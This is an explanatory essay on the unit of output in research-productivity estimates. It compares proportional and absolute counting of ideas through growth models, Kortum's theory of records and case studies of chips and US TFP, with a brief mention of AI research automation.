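# Counting each equal percentage improvement as one idea: the output unit in estimates of research productivity, from economic growth to AI

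## What does it mean to count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement?

Research productivity is the amount of new technology that a given amount of research effort yields. Economists estimate it for whole economies and for single technologies, such as computer chips or seed corn, because growth in living standards depends on both the amount of research and its productivity. Effort is fairly easy to measure by counting researchers or adding up what firms and governments spend on them. Output is harder to measure because research produces ideas, which have no natural unit. The transistor could be counted as one idea or several hundred, and a tally that gave it the same weight as a better coffee cup lid would be of little use.

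Economists therefore measure ideas by their effects. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that measured capital and labour do not explain. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, and extra machines and workers account for 2 points of that, TFP has grown by about 1 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it changes whenever the estimates of output, capital or labour change. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, cites one estimate that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6 percent a year in the decades after 1978 and another that puts the growth close to zero. The gap comes from a disagreement about how large the Chinese economy was in 1978.

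### Two ways to count the same improvement

Even with a perfect index of technology, we would have to decide how large a rise in the index counts as one unit of research output. Suppose two technologies both rise from 100 to 110 in a year. The next year, one grows by another 10% and reaches 121, while the other gains another 10 points and reaches 120.

| Technology | Level | Gain in index points | Gain in percent | Gain in the natural logarithm |
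|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 100, 110, 121 | 10, then 11 | 10, then 10 | 0.095, then 0.095 |
| Additive | 100, 110, 120 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 9.1 | 0.095, then 0.087 |

The growth rate is the gain divided by the starting level. The logarithm appears in the table because it turns multiplication into addition. Multiplying a number by 1.1 adds 0.095 to its natural logarithm, whether the number is 100 or 100 million. Equal percentage improvements are therefore equal changes in the logarithm, and economists use the two phrases interchangeably.

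A *proportional unit* of research output counts equal percentage improvements as equal amounts of output. By that unit, the compounding technology had two equally productive years, and the additive technology had a slightly less productive second year. An *absolute unit* counts equal additive improvements as equal amounts of output. By that unit, the additive technology had two equally productive years, and the compounding technology had a more productive second year.

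After two years the disagreement is small. But if both patterns continue for fifty years, with ten researchers working on each technology throughout, the compounding technology ends at about 11,700 and the additive technology at 600. Absolute and proportional units both describe the researchers' output accurately. In absolute units, the researchers on the compounding technology now produce more than a hundred times as much per year as they did at the start. In proportional units, their output has not changed, while the output of the researchers on the additive technology has fallen by more than four fifths.

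### The convenient definition

The best-known work on the subject uses the proportional unit. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, began from an equation at the heart of many models of economic growth:

(dA/dt)/A = αS

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and S (for "scientists") is the amount of research effort. The left-hand side divides dA/dt by A to give the growth rate of technology, which is TFP growth when A is TFP. The constant α converts research effort into growth. If the equation holds, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a fixed rate forever.

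To connect the growth rate with ideas, Bloom and colleagues had to settle what an idea is. They admitted that even the question "What are the units of ideas?" is troublesome, and then followed earlier growth theorists in choosing the unit so that a constant flow of new ideas produces constant exponential growth. Each new idea, on average, raises incomes by a constant percentage instead of a constant number of dollars. With that choice the growth rate simply *is* the number of new ideas per year, up to a scale factor, and research productivity follows by division:

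research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ number of effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research input in "effective" researchers. They divided total research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. They made this adjustment because much research spending goes on equipment and materials, and because researchers differ in talent.

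*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* calls its unit "clearly just a convenient definition" and says that in some ways a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The remark stayed in the published article. In *Is the fact that ideas are nonrival the key to economic growth* (2020), a reader at the blog New Savanna asked why the paper did not use the more accurate title, and could suggest only custom as the reason.

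The economist Brad DeLong also questioned this way of counting, in response to an early draft of the working paper. Computer chips had by then gone through some 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s, making them roughly 32 million times as dense. In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) found it odd to be surprised that the step from 32 million to 64 million takes far more researchers than the step from 1 to 2 once did. Measured proportionally, both steps are one doubling and count as the same amount of research output. DeLong objected that exponential models are easy to write down, which is a poor reason to make them the default. When the working paper appeared that September, DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, granted that ideas were getting harder to find under the paper's specification, and asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

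According to The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology and industry, "a 1% increase in GDP" is a more meaningful quantity than "a $200 billion increase". That seems right, since $200 billion matters far more in a small economy than in a large one. But this argument is about which changes in income matter to people. Deciding whether a 1 percent gain is also a sensible measure of how much research somebody did requires a theory of where ideas come from.

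### A definition and a hypothesis

Two statements lie close together in this literature, and readers often run them into one.

- One idea is a constant percentage gain.
- Constant research effort yields constant percentage growth.

The statement about ideas is a definition, so no data could refute it, though the unit it defines may turn out to be clumsy for some purposes. The statement about effort is a hypothesis and may well be false. It follows from the definition only if a constant number of researchers finds a constant number of ideas per year. Bloom and colleagues accepted the definition and tested this premise, which they express as research productivity being equal to a constant, α.

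They tested whether research productivity is constant because, if it is, a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the economy's growth rate. By their account, most growth models of the preceding decade assumed constant research productivity.

The data reject the hypothesis. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States rose 23-fold while TFP growth failed to rise with it. Defenders of constant research productivity had an answer ready, which was that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so that the effort devoted to each kind might not have grown at all. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at chips, crops, diseases and individual firms one at a time, and research productivity fell in nearly every case. (By one of their two measures for cotton, it rose.)

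A fixed number of researchers does not keep a technology growing at a fixed rate. That is most of the finding, and even someone who dislikes the proportional unit can accept it, because it can be stated without the word "idea". The unit matters once someone describes the result as ideas becoming harder to find. In the fifty-year example above, ten researchers added ten points to the additive technology every year, yet their research productivity fell sharply when measured in proportional units.

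### The Jones law of motion

If constant effort does not give constant growth, the equation needs another term. Charles Jones, one of the four authors of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, had proposed one in 1995. Erdil and colleagues write this *Jones law of motion* as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where I is research input, θ is a constant, and the left-hand side is again the growth rate of technology.

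The exponent β (beta) measures how fast percentage improvements become harder to find as technology advances. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes this as a "fishing-out effect", in which the easiest improvements are found first. If β is zero, A^(−β) equals 1 at every level of technology, and with λ equal to 1 the law reduces to the simple equation above. If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

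The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to more effort at the same moment. Ord calls the usual case, where λ is below 1, the "stepping-on-toes effect", because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. With λ at 0.75, doubling the workforce overnight raises the growth rate by about 68 percent instead of 100. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because they reasoned that less talented recruits already count for less through their lower wages. When they used 0.75 instead, research productivity still fell in nearly every case.

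The law also shows how the two units of output are related. Multiplying both sides by A turns the growth rate into an absolute speed:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ

Suppose β is one half and technology quadruples while research effort stays constant. The growth rate halves but the absolute speed doubles, so each researcher produces half as much in proportional units and twice as much in absolute units. With constant effort, absolute gains stay constant at β = 1, as with the additive technology, and shrink only when β exceeds 1. "Ideas are getting harder to find" therefore means β is above 0 if we count percentages and above 1 if we count index points.

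For medical research, Bloom and colleagues measured output as years of life saved per 1,000 people, an additive measure rather than a percentage one. They reported no β for those cases because "units would matter".

With β above zero, a constant research effort cannot sustain exponential growth. Solving the equation shows that A^β then rises in a straight line over time, so if β is 2, technology grows only with the square root of time. Steady exponential growth requires research input that itself keeps growing, and growth theorists call models with this property *semi-endogenous*. How fast the input must grow follows from the law in two lines. In steady growth the left-hand side is constant, so A^(−β) I^λ must be constant too. Take logarithms, differentiate with respect to time, and write g for a growth rate:

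λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore λ/β = g_A / g_I

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or r. In steady growth it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is one half, so technology grows at 2 percent a year when research input grows at 4 percent. Ho and Whitfill put this more simply in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where the returns are r if doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^r. The ratio describes the long run, after growth has settled, while the immediate response to extra researchers depends only on λ.

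Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes an r of about 0.32 for the United States economy from the work of Bloom and colleagues, which means that TFP has risen by roughly a quarter with each doubling of research effort. The ratio r = λ/β is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the same economy, which gives a similar r of 0.31, although Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1. Erdil and colleagues nevertheless call dividing the growth rate of TFP by that of research effort the "naive" method, good for rough estimates but liable to mislead when growth is unsteady and λ is small.

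All of this assumes that someone has already chosen what A is. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the technology level "has no natural units". Data on progress therefore cannot determine β by themselves. A researcher with a record of efficiency X might put X itself into the law, or its logarithm, or its exponential. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the version that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. If a test score gains five points a year while the research budget doubles every three years, their rule favors the exponential of the score, because the score itself grows only linearly. The rule is a reasonable way to get the equation to fit, and it means that researchers adopt the proportional unit when they choose A, before they estimate anything.

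The choice of unit has become pressing for AI because AI companies now leave most of their coding to their own models, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If those models come to do all the research, research input will grow along with the technology, and progress will speed up if r is above 1 and fade if it is below. Chan and colleagues add that it is still unclear how to measure A, the quality of AI software, in that calculation.

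## Why would an idea be worth a constant percentage?

When Bloom and colleagues chose to count each equal percentage gain as one idea, they cited growth models from the early 1990s by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, as well as a 1997 theory by Samuel Kortum that treats research as random search. The growth models assume that an idea is worth a constant percentage. Kortum gave an argument for this assumption, but the argument works only if the quality of undiscovered techniques follows a particular distribution.

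### Models that assume the percentage

In the models of Aghion and Howitt and of Grossman and Helpman, every product has a quality, and each innovation multiplies that quality by the same factor. Economists call these *quality-ladder* models because each innovation climbs one rung, and the rungs are equally far apart in percentage terms. If a fixed team of researchers innovates at a steady pace, quality grows at a constant percentage rate. If each innovation added a fixed amount instead, the percentage growth rate would fall as quality rose. Theorists assume the equal percentage spacing, and nothing in the models explains it.

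Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 takes a different route to the same destination. An idea in that model is a design for a new kind of good, and A is the number of designs, so each idea adds exactly one to A. Taken alone, that is an absolute unit. Growth is nevertheless exponential, because researchers build on all the existing designs, and Romer assumed that this help raises their productivity one for one. When the stock of designs doubles, each researcher produces twice as many new designs a year. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write a relation of this type as

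dA/dt = ωAS

where S is the number of scientists and ω (omega) is their productivity. Dividing by A gives back the simple equation of Bloom and colleagues, with ω in the place of α.

Romer's *knowledge spillover* offers a reason for the proportional unit. If a scientist today finds ten times as many designs as a scientist did a century ago, purely because there are ten times as many designs to build on, then dividing by A removes the effect of those earlier designs and leaves the contribution of the scientist's own effort, which is a defensible thing to measure. Agrawal and colleagues use the proportional unit for consistency with earlier work, but they call it a demanding measure and think that new ideas per scientist, ωA, would arguably be more natural.

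The spillover also has to be exactly the right strength. Suppose each researcher's output of designs is proportional to A^φ instead of A (φ is 1 − β in the Jones law of motion). A fixed number of researchers then produces constant growth only if φ equals 1. If φ is 0.9, the growth rate halves by the time the stock of designs has risen a thousandfold. If φ is 1.1, the growth rate doubles over the same rise, and the number of designs becomes infinite in a finite time.

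Theorists chose that value to get *balanced growth*, a path along which growth rates stay constant. This was reasonable, since income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1870, and models with constant growth rates are much easier to solve. But steady growth is not evidence about the size of an idea. Research effort grew steeply for much of that time, so the number of ideas per year may well have risen too. Each idea could then have added a smaller and smaller percentage while the growth rate stayed the same.

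Agrawal and colleagues tried to derive Romer's proportionality from an explicit model of discovery, and they had to assume a lot to do so. In their model, a team looks for a new idea among the combinations of A existing ones. There are 2^A − 1 combinations, or about a thousand for ten ideas and a million for twenty. The team can effectively search only a small fraction of them. In the extreme case that Agrawal and colleagues adopt, it searches 0.69 × A combinations, or about 7 for ten ideas and 14 for twenty. Each of these has the same small chance of success. The chance that the team finds something is then 1 − e^(−cA) for some constant c, which is close to cA when cA is small.

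They acknowledge making "strong assumptions" to reach this linear result. The assumption that cA is small looks the most fragile, because A grows and a probability cannot exceed 1. The team's chance of success is 63 percent when cA reaches 1 and 95 percent when it reaches 3. Beyond that, more knowledge hardly helps.

### Counting records

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working paper that preceded the 1997 article, Kortum (1994) modeled researchers as searching for better techniques by trial. For example, each time a plant breeder tries to improve corn, the result is a variety whose quality is a random draw from a fixed pool of undiscovered varieties. Most draws are worse than the corn farmers already grow, and nobody adopts them. A draw matters only if it is a *record*, meaning that it beats everything found before.

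How many records will the breeder set in N attempts? The first attempt always sets one. The second beats the first with probability one half. The third is the best of three with probability one third, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best, and by the same reasoning the hundredth attempt sets a record with probability 1/100. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

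A thousand attempts yield about 7.5 records, and a million yield about 14.4. The formula holds for any continuous distribution of quality, as long as the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the example of daily temperature readings in Palo Alto. After K days of readings, the chance that today is the hottest is 1/K if the climate is not changing, regardless of how temperatures there are distributed.

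Records quickly become rarer. The first thousand attempts yield about seven, and the next seven take another 999,000 attempts. For records to keep arriving at a steady rate, the total number of attempts must grow exponentially, and so must research effort. Ideas get harder to find in this ordinary sense, and the argument so far does not use percentages.

### What a record is worth

The percentage by which a new record beats the old best depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how fast the chance of drawing an idea above a given quality falls as that quality rises. Three tail shapes are easy to work out. Let x be the best quality so far.

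With a *Pareto tail*, the chance that a draw exceeds q is q^(−k), so doubling the standard always divides the chance by the same number. The chance that a record beats x by at least a factor y is

(xy)^(−k) ÷ x^(−k) = y^(−k)

and x has dropped out. A record's percentage gain has the same distribution whether the technology is primitive or advanced. The average gain is 1/(k − 1) when k is above 1, as *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on Kortum's theory, derives. If k is 5, the average record is a 25 percent improvement.

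With an *exponential tail*, the chance that a draw exceeds q is e^(−cq), so raising q by a fixed amount always divides the chance by the same number. If a draw beats the current record x, the chance that it does so by at least d is e^(−c(x+d)) ÷ e^(−cx), which is e^(−cd). This doesn't depend on x either, but here each new record adds a constant average *amount*, 1/c, rather than a constant percentage.

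Some qualities, such as an engine's efficiency, have a ceiling. Suppose that near a ceiling B, the chance that a draw exceeds q is proportional to (B − q)^k. Then a new record has probability s^k of shrinking the remaining gap to a fraction s of its old size or less, regardless of how high the old best was. On average, a new record closes 1/(k + 1) of the gap.

In each of the three cases in the table, quality starts at 1 and the first improvement adds 0.25 on average. The "best quality" is the median across many repetitions of the same search.

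| Upper tail | What an average record adds | Best quality after 1,000 draws | Best quality after 1,000,000 draws | Average gain from the next record, in percent of the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 5 | 25 percent | 4.3 | 17.1 | 25, then 25 |
| Exponential, average step 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 8.9, then 5.5 |
| Ceiling at 2, k = 3 | A quarter of the remaining gap | 1.91 | 1.99 | 1.2, then 0.11 |

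Every row has the same number of records, 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. Counting breakthroughs would therefore not distinguish the rows, even though technology has risen seventeenfold in one and nearly stopped rising in another.

Kortum proved that the Pareto distribution is the only one for which a new record's percentage gain does not depend on the previous best. He also noted that the exponential distribution is the only one for which the absolute gain does not depend on it. The search argument can therefore justify a proportional unit, an absolute unit or a "share of the remaining gap" unit, depending on the tail of the distribution from which ideas are drawn.

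The Pareto case also implies the Jones law of motion. The best of N draws rises roughly in proportion to N^(1/k). If each researcher makes a fixed number of draws a year, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−k) × I, which is the Jones law with β equal to k and λ equal to 1. The exponent β, which is fitted to data in estimates, is here the steepness of the Pareto tail. With k at 5, every doubling of technology multiplies the number of draws needed for each new record by 2^5, or 32.

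### Flat patents and rising research

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, developed the theory to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had both stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. Models in which inventions rise in proportion to the number of researchers could not account for this.

If patents go only to records, we should expect the number of patents per year to stay flat. Suppose research grows by 4 percent a year. In the long run, the accumulated number of draws on each product also grows by 4 percent a year, and each product has a new record about once every 25 years. An economy with a million products would then issue about 40,000 patents a year, even as its research workforce kept doubling. This part of the theory holds whatever the shape of the distribution's tail.

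Kortum's working paper starts from a constant flow of patents and steady percentage growth in productivity. It concludes that the average patent must be worth a constant percentage, which is possible only with a Pareto tail. Because the paper infers the tail from the constant percentage, the tail can't be used as evidence for the percentage unit. The theory does show that the unit is compatible with a sensible account of how people invent things, which the quality ladder never provided.

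In Kortum's model, people keep doing research even though each record costs more to find than the last, because records also become more valuable as a growing population buys more of each improved product. In equilibrium, the value of a record rises exactly as fast as the cost of finding it, and a constant fraction of the workforce stays in research.

Matching the magnitudes was harder. Kortum fitted the model to American data for 1957 to 1989, when the number of industrial scientists and engineers grew by 3.6 percent a year and TFP in private business by 1.3 percent. The ratio is 0.36, which puts k at about 2.8. With that value, the model implied that research should take about four times its actual 3.3 percent share of the nation's pay, even when people in the model discounted the future at 11 percent a year. A ratio of 0.05 to 0.1, which statistical studies of research spending tended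 to support, gave about the right share, but research then explained as little as 0.2 percentage points of annual growth, with the rest coming from outside the model. Patents in the model also lost their value too slowly. Their owners should give up about 3.6 percent of a given year's patents annually, while in Germany the figure for patents at least five years old was nearly always above 10 percent. Kortum suspected that the difference came from imitation, which the model leaves out. These misses mostly concern what inventors earn, and I would not count them heavily against the percentage step itself.

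### Recipes

A Pareto tail is a strong assumption. Jones is uncomfortable with it because economists usually explain other Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes and incomes, as the result of a growth process, while this theory assumes one in order to explain growth. The theory also doesn't account for the common observation that new ideas are combinations of old ones.

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) had built a growth model around that observation. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Combinations multiply so fast that a shortage of them never limits growth, and Weitzman concluded that the limit is our ability to process potential ideas into usable form. This helps only a little with the question of what an idea is worth, because the combinations explain why ideas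 don't run out but, as Jones points out, play essentially no formal part in setting the growth rate.

Jones combined Weitzman's combinations with Kortum's draws. In this model, an idea is a recipe that includes or omits each of m ingredients, so there are 2^m recipes. Researchers add ingredients and learn how good the new recipes are. Most are no good. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million, so the formula for records gives 7.5 records after ten ingredients and 14.4 after twenty. Records become rarer as draws accumulate, but each further ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which is enough to add about 0.7 of a record however many ingredients there already are.

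If the recipes instead have an exponential tail, each record adds a constant amount, and productivity rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and each evaluates a fixed number of ingredients, both ingredients and productivity eventually grow by 1 percent a year. Growth is exponential even though every idea adds the same absolute amount and therefore an ever smaller percentage. Jones calls ideas "large" in Kortum's model and "small" in this one.

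In this version, each researcher finds the same number of records every year, and the records never get smaller in absolute terms. Research productivity in proportional units still falls, because the law of motion has a β of 1. Someone counting records would report that ideas had not become harder to find.

Other thin tails give other values of β, and a tail that falls like e^(−q^w) gives a β equal to w. For example, if recipe quality follows a normal distribution, the best recipe rises with the square root of the number of ingredients, and β is 2. With w at 3, the recipe model obeys the Jones law of motion with β at 3 and λ at 1, and so does Kortum's model with a Pareto exponent of 3. Both imply returns to research of one third, close to the usual estimate for the United States economy. But a record is worth a constant percentage in Kortum's model and a shrinking one in the recipe model.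 Data on growth and research effort alone can't distinguish the two models, which seems the best reason to treat the percentage unit as a convention until some other kind of evidence comes in.

The recipe model also depends on assumptions about the tail, but Jones has replaced one special tail with a family of more familiar ones. The normal, exponential and gamma distributions all produce steady growth. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy, productivity rises only in a straight line, even though the number of recipes grows explosively.

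For a constant number of researchers to sustain constant growth, as in Romer's model, the *logarithm* of quality must have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. Half of all new records would then at least square the previous best, for example raising quality from 10 to 100 or more. Jones offers this as an illustration of the method, not a realistic account, because it implies far more inequality in firm sizes than we see.

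| Number of draws per year | A tail that gives steady growth | Flow of records | Worth of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (Romer) | Log-Pareto | Falling | A rising percentage |
| Growing exponentially (Kortum) | Pareto | Constant | A constant percentage |
| Growing faster than exponentially (Jones) | Exponential | Growing exponentially | A constant amount, so a falling percentage |

### Looking for the tail

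Nobody can sample techniques that nobody has discovered, so evidence about the tail has to be indirect.

The value of inventions, which varies enormously, might offer some evidence. Kortum mentions that the economist F. M. Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to the values of patents as early as 1965, but adds that these were private values, meaning what a patent earns its owner, whereas the theory concerns the improvement itself. A half-percent saving in the cost of making steel may earn more than a tenfold improvement in some laboratory instrument, so a fat tail in earnings may reflect differences in market size more than in how large the improvements were.

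The two models also differ in the flow of records, which should be constant in Kortum's model and rising in the recipe model. Jones finds that counts of patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours the recipe model if a patent or a publication has meant the same thing throughout.

The gap between the best technique and the second best is evidence for Pareto tails instead. With a Pareto tail, the distribution of the leader's percentage advantage is stable over time. Markups are stable too, because a firm can charge more than its costs only to the extent that its technique beats the next one. With an exponential tail, the leader's advantage stays constant in absolute terms, so it shrinks towards zero in percentage terms. Markups and productivity differences between firms should then disappear in the long run, which Jones concedes does not match the facts. He takes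 the mismatch as a reason to look for a richer theory of why firms differ, one that does not rely on the distribution of ideas. For now, the persistent differences between firms conflict with the counts of ideas, which favour thin tails, and neither kind of evidence is clean enough to settle the question.

### Do researchers draw at random?

The arithmetic of records assumes independent draws from an unchanging pool. Real research departs from these assumptions in several ways, some of which matter more than others for the output unit.

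Recipes that share most of their ingredients are probably similar in quality, so a thousand cakes that differ only in how much sugar they contain count as far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Jones leaves this problem to later work, but expects the results to carry over if the similarity in quality falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

Someone must also evaluate all these recipes, and thirty ingredients already make a billion. Jones replies that people can immediately discard bad combinations such as chicken ice cream, and that chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny share of the possible lines of play. Only the truly new ideas would take up a researcher's time, and in the simplest version of the model their number grows at the same rate as the number of researchers. This is plausible, but it depends on researchers having judgment like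 a grandmaster's, which the model does not describe.

Agrawal and colleagues focus on that judgment. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that scientists guess far better than chance. In their example, a team that wants a drug to bind to a malfunctioning protein uses existing knowledge to choose a promising family of molecules, then generates candidates from it and tests them. AI tools can help narrow the search. If good judgment always makes each draw ten times as likely to be useful, records arrive sooner but each is worth as much as before. But judgment that improves as technology advances changes the pool from which ideas are drawn.

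*Innovation as a search process* objects that researchers who kept searching "the same old distribution" after the state of the art had moved on would be ignoring what they had learned. In practice, they learn to aim at more advanced techniques than they would previously have thought of. Kortum's published model also allows the pool to improve as research accumulates. The note models learning in a simple way, by letting the worst technique that anyone would come up with rise in proportion to the current best. If the Pareto exponent is 5 and the worst technique is always half as good as the current best, then one discovery in 32 is always an improvement, so a constant number of researchers again produces constant growth.

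Once the whole pool moves up with the current best, the Pareto tail is no longer needed. Suppose each attempt yields a new technique with the existing one's productivity multiplied by a random factor, usually below 1 and occasionally above it. The factors above 1 have the same distribution at every level of technology, so the average improvement is a constant percentage whether the tail is fat or thin. This may be the most intuitive case for the proportional unit. An engineer adjusting the parts of an existing engine tries to cut its fuel use by a few percent, and it seems natural that the size of the cut should scale with what the engine burns now.

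Taken literally, however, the same assumption makes research productivity constant, which almost all the case studies by Bloom and colleagues contradict. Keeping the constant percentage requires a further assumption, that successful adjustments become rarer as technology advances while their average size stays the same. Jones prefers to assume that the set of possible technologies never changes, and that inventions come in a certain order because some are ingredients of others, as the telephone and the semiconductor were of the smartphone. The worth of the next idea then depends once more on the shape of the tail.

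## Are ideas still getting harder to find when improvements are counted in absolute amounts?

Counting improvements in absolute amounts instead of percentages reverses the conclusion for computer chips, but not for the United States economy. The average researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than the average researcher did in 1971. In the economy as a whole, each researcher adds much less to productivity than in 1948, whether gains are counted in percentages or absolute amounts.

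### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this growth as constant since 1971, at about 35 percent a year. That rate compounds continuously, so the number rises by 41 percent from one year to the next. Continuous rates are convenient because the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator.

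To measure research effort, they converted the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment into effective researchers. The result was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, which is growth of 6.8 percent a year. (The early draft that DeLong criticized had put the increase at 25-fold.)

Measured in percentage terms, researchers produced the same 35 percent improvement every year, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many of them. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

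In absolute units, output is the number of transistors added to a chip each year. Because the transistor count doubled every two years, the number added each year did too, growing about 3 million-fold over 43 years. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the average researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Output per researcher therefore rose about 28 percent a year, the 35 percent growth in output minus the 6.8 percent growth in researchers.

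Disputes about which research to count don't change this. The narrowest count that Bloom and colleagues tried for the whole industry rose 8-fold and the broadest 26-fold. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Even using the Intel figure, absolute gains per researcher rose more than 8,000-fold.

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, tried another selection of firms, made up of TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, and suppliers of chip-making equipment. This leaves out research on chip design, which often aims at something other than packing in more transistors. Research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, and Ricón concluded that no plausible selection of firms would make research productivity constant. That is right in proportional units. But if transistor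 density kept to Moore's law, it rose about a thousandfold over those twenty years, so absolute gains per researcher rose more than a hundredfold.

### The whole economy

Erdil and colleagues report that in the United States from 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Over those 66 years, TFP rose about 2.5-fold and research effort about 30-fold.

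If TFP growth was steady, research productivity in proportional units fell about 30-fold. In absolute units, the annual gain was 2.5 times as large at the end as at the start, but it took 30 times as many researchers to produce, so research productivity still fell about 12-fold.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | United States TFP, 1948–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology, per year | 35% | 1.41% |
| Growth of research effort, per year | 6.8% | 5.15% |
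| Research productivity, proportional unit | Falls 6.8% a year, 18-fold in all | Falls 5.15% a year, 30-fold in all |
| Research productivity, absolute unit | Rises 28% a year, 165,000-fold in all | Falls 3.7% a year, 12-fold in all |

A longer period gives much the same result. Bloom and colleagues found that proportional research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold, and slower TFP growth accounts for the rest of the fall. TFP roughly tripled over those decades, so research productivity in absolute units fell about 14-fold.

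This arithmetic doesn't show that the researchers caused the growth. Erdil and colleagues tested whether measured research effort affected TFP, and they could not rule out an effect of zero at the usual standards of significance. If effort had no effect, the falling ratio would mean only that the number of researchers grew faster than TFP did.

### The rule behind the two answers

Write A for technology, I for research effort and g for a growth rate. The absolute gain per researcher is

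(dA/dt) ÷ I = g_A × A ÷ I

If technology grows steadily, g_A is constant and only A and I change, so the absolute gain per researcher grows at the rate g_A − g_I. It rises exactly when technology grows faster than research effort, that is, when the returns to research, r = g_A/g_I, exceed 1. The value of r is about 5 for chips and about 0.27 for the economy.

In proportional units, the output is g_A itself, so research productivity is g_A ÷ I. If g_A is steady, this measure falls at the rate research effort rises, g_I, no matter how fast the technology is improving.

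Bloom and colleagues were puzzled that research productivity fell faster in semiconductors, one of the fastest-improving technologies in history, than in the economy as a whole. They estimate that β, which measures how fast percentage gains become harder to find, is only 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy. Research productivity still fell faster in chips because firms wanted better chips badly enough to keep enlarging the research effort.

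The rule doesn't depend on the Jones law of motion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a general function in which discoveries depend on research effort and the existing level of technology. When growth is steady, g_A/g_R (R is the paper's symbol for effort) again equals the returns to research. Those returns are now the percentage response of discoveries to 1 percent more effort, divided by one minus their percentage response to 1 percent more technology. The equality is approximate when growth is nearly steady.

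When growth is not steady, estimates of β show whether absolute gains per researcher are rising or falling. Bloom and colleagues calculated β by dividing the annual decline in proportional research productivity by the technology's growth rate. Absolute gains per researcher grow at that growth rate minus the decline, so they rise if β is below 1 and fall if it is above 1.

For publicly traded firms followed over three decades, β is 1.1 when output is measured by sales, 0.9 by market value, 1.1 by sales per employee and 1.8 by employment. By the first three measures, absolute gains per researcher changed by about 1 percent a year or less, even though proportional research productivity fell by between 4.5 and 11 percent a year. For crops, all but one of the eight estimates of β are 2.5 or higher, so research productivity fell in both absolute and proportional terms.

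Absolute gains per researcher can fall even if discoveries have not become harder in themselves. Suppose β is 0.8 and λ, the response of output to more simultaneous research effort, is 0.5. A team of fixed size would then make larger absolute gains every year. But r is 0.625, so if the research workforce grows steadily, gains per researcher fall because researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work.

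Medical research is a check that needs no conversion, because Bloom and colleagues measured its output in absolute units from the start. They counted years of life saved because life expectancy in the United States has risen in a nearly straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Between 1968 and 2011, the years saved from heart disease fell 5-fold per scientific publication and 25-fold per clinical trial. For all cancers combined, from 1975 to 2006, the declines were only 1.2-fold per publication and about 5-fold per trial, and productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

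They also counted newly approved drugs, a measure they acknowledge is crude. Approvals per effective researcher fell 5-fold between 1970 and 2014. The percentage unit can't explain this decline, because the count doesn't use percentages.

### Density or width?

Counting improvements in absolute amounts requires choosing which quantity to measure. An engineer can describe the same chip by how many transistors fit into a given area or by how wide its features are. Halving the width quadruples the density. Shrinking features from 1,000 nanometres to 500 therefore increases density by the same factor as shrinking them from 20 to 10, but the first reduces the width by 500 nanometres and the second by only 10.

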